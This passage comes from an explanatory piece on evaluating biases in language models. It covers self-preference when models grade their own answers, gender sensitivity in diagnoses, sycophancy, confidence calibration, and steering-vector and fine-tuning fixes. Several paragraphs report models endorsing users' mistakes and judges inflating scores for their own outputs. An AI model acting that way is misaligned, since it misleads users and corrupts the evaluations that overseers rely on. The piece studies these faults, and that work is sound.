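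When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The models' ranking also changed considerably, so a developer who relied on the earlier figures might have tried to fix the wrong grader.

Another audit confirmed the original finding. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, then compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other models' rankings of it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding them would not have prevented it.

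An ideal reasoner with misleading evidence might also favor its own wrong answers. If its evidence favors the wrong treatment, it will recommend that treatment and give high marks to anyone who does the same. To test for this, the evaluator can compare the grader's answer with other models' answers that make the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tried this and got similar but less precise results, so shared mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining self-preference.

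### What a baseline can't tell an evaluator

A chance or paraphrase baseline shows how much a score would move without the feature under test, but not how much that feature should move it. Yang and colleagues say their method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

In the biography test, whether Qwen reacted too much or too little to gender depends on what the ideal reasoner knows. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 50% of professors are women, and that gender is independent of the other evidence in a biography. Changing a man into a woman should then lower the log-odds of "professor" by the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, so Qwen's shift of 0.5 was too small. But Yang and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of men and women for each profession. If the ideal reasoner knew this, it should not have reacted to gender at all, and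 Qwen's shift was too large. An evaluator could also decide that a model should ignore gender for reasons of fairness, even when it is informative. That is a legitimate goal, but the evaluator has to state it because it can't be derived from any baseline.

Subtracting a baseline can also hide a fault in the model. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its diagnoses because of a paraphrase, while an ideal reasoner would have changed none. Subtracting this figure shows that the model isn't especially sensitive to gender, but it doesn't show that the model's diagnoses are reliable.

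### The objection from harm

A patient whose diagnosis changes with the wording of their notes may be harmed whether or not gender played a part. The same objection applies to comparisons with an ideal reasoner. Someone who loses money because of a confident false answer, or whose mistake a chatbot endorses, is no better off knowing that an ideal reasoner would have done the same. Martorell and colleagues add that biases too small to matter in one conversation could shift the distribution of power when millions of people use these models, even if nobody intends it.

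Raw scores are still worth reporting because they are evidence about harm. The excess over the null helps developers find the cause and choose a remedy. If confident errors are common but there is no excess, the model is already making good use of what it knows. Correcting its reasoning won't help, but developers could give it better information, have it ask more questions or warn users about its limits. If the excess is large, changing how the model reasons or reports its confidence may well help.

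However, many raw bias scores don't measure harm very well. The second of the two calibrated models above has much higher confidence in its wrong answers, but it makes 10 errors per 100 questions instead of 25. Someone who relied only on answers with at least 90% confidence would be wrong 5% of the time with either model, and the second would give them more than twice as many such answers. Similarly, a sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong counts the harm of listening to users but none of the benefit. To measure harm, an evaluator needs realistic questions and users, and some estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

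Lowering a raw score can also make a model worse. Suppose the developer of the second model subtracts 20 points from all its stated confidences. Its average confidence on wrong answers falls from 87% to 67%, the same as the first model's. But its overall average confidence is now 70%, although it is right 90% of the time, and the average squared error of its confidence rises from 0.087 to 0.127. A user who acts only on answers with at least 85% confidence could use 75 out of 100 answers before the change and none after it.

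When researchers tried to make models less sycophantic, the models also became less willing to believe textbooks. An attempt to reduce self-preference had a similar side effect. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and used the majority vote of three other models to decide which was better. They then tried to reduce Llama's self-preference by adding a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the network's internal activity. Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the votes in which Llama had wrongly chosen its own summary. But those three also reversed 47% to 93% of its correct votes for its own summary, and 20% to 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5's.

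Whether a vector makes a grader more accurate depends on how often the grader was already right. The vector that reversed the fewest of Llama's correct votes for itself still reversed 47% of them, along with 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. In 100 votes by a grader that was right 70% of the time, such a vector would correct about 29 of the 30 errors but reverse about 34 of the 70 correct votes, lowering accuracy to about 65%. It would help only a grader that was wrong at least a third of the time.

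Barzdukas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on examples of good and bad votes. This reversed 49% of the unjustified votes, about half the share that the vectors reversed, but only 8% to 11% of the correct votes. If those rates held on new examples, the same grader's accuracy would rise from 70% to about 78%.
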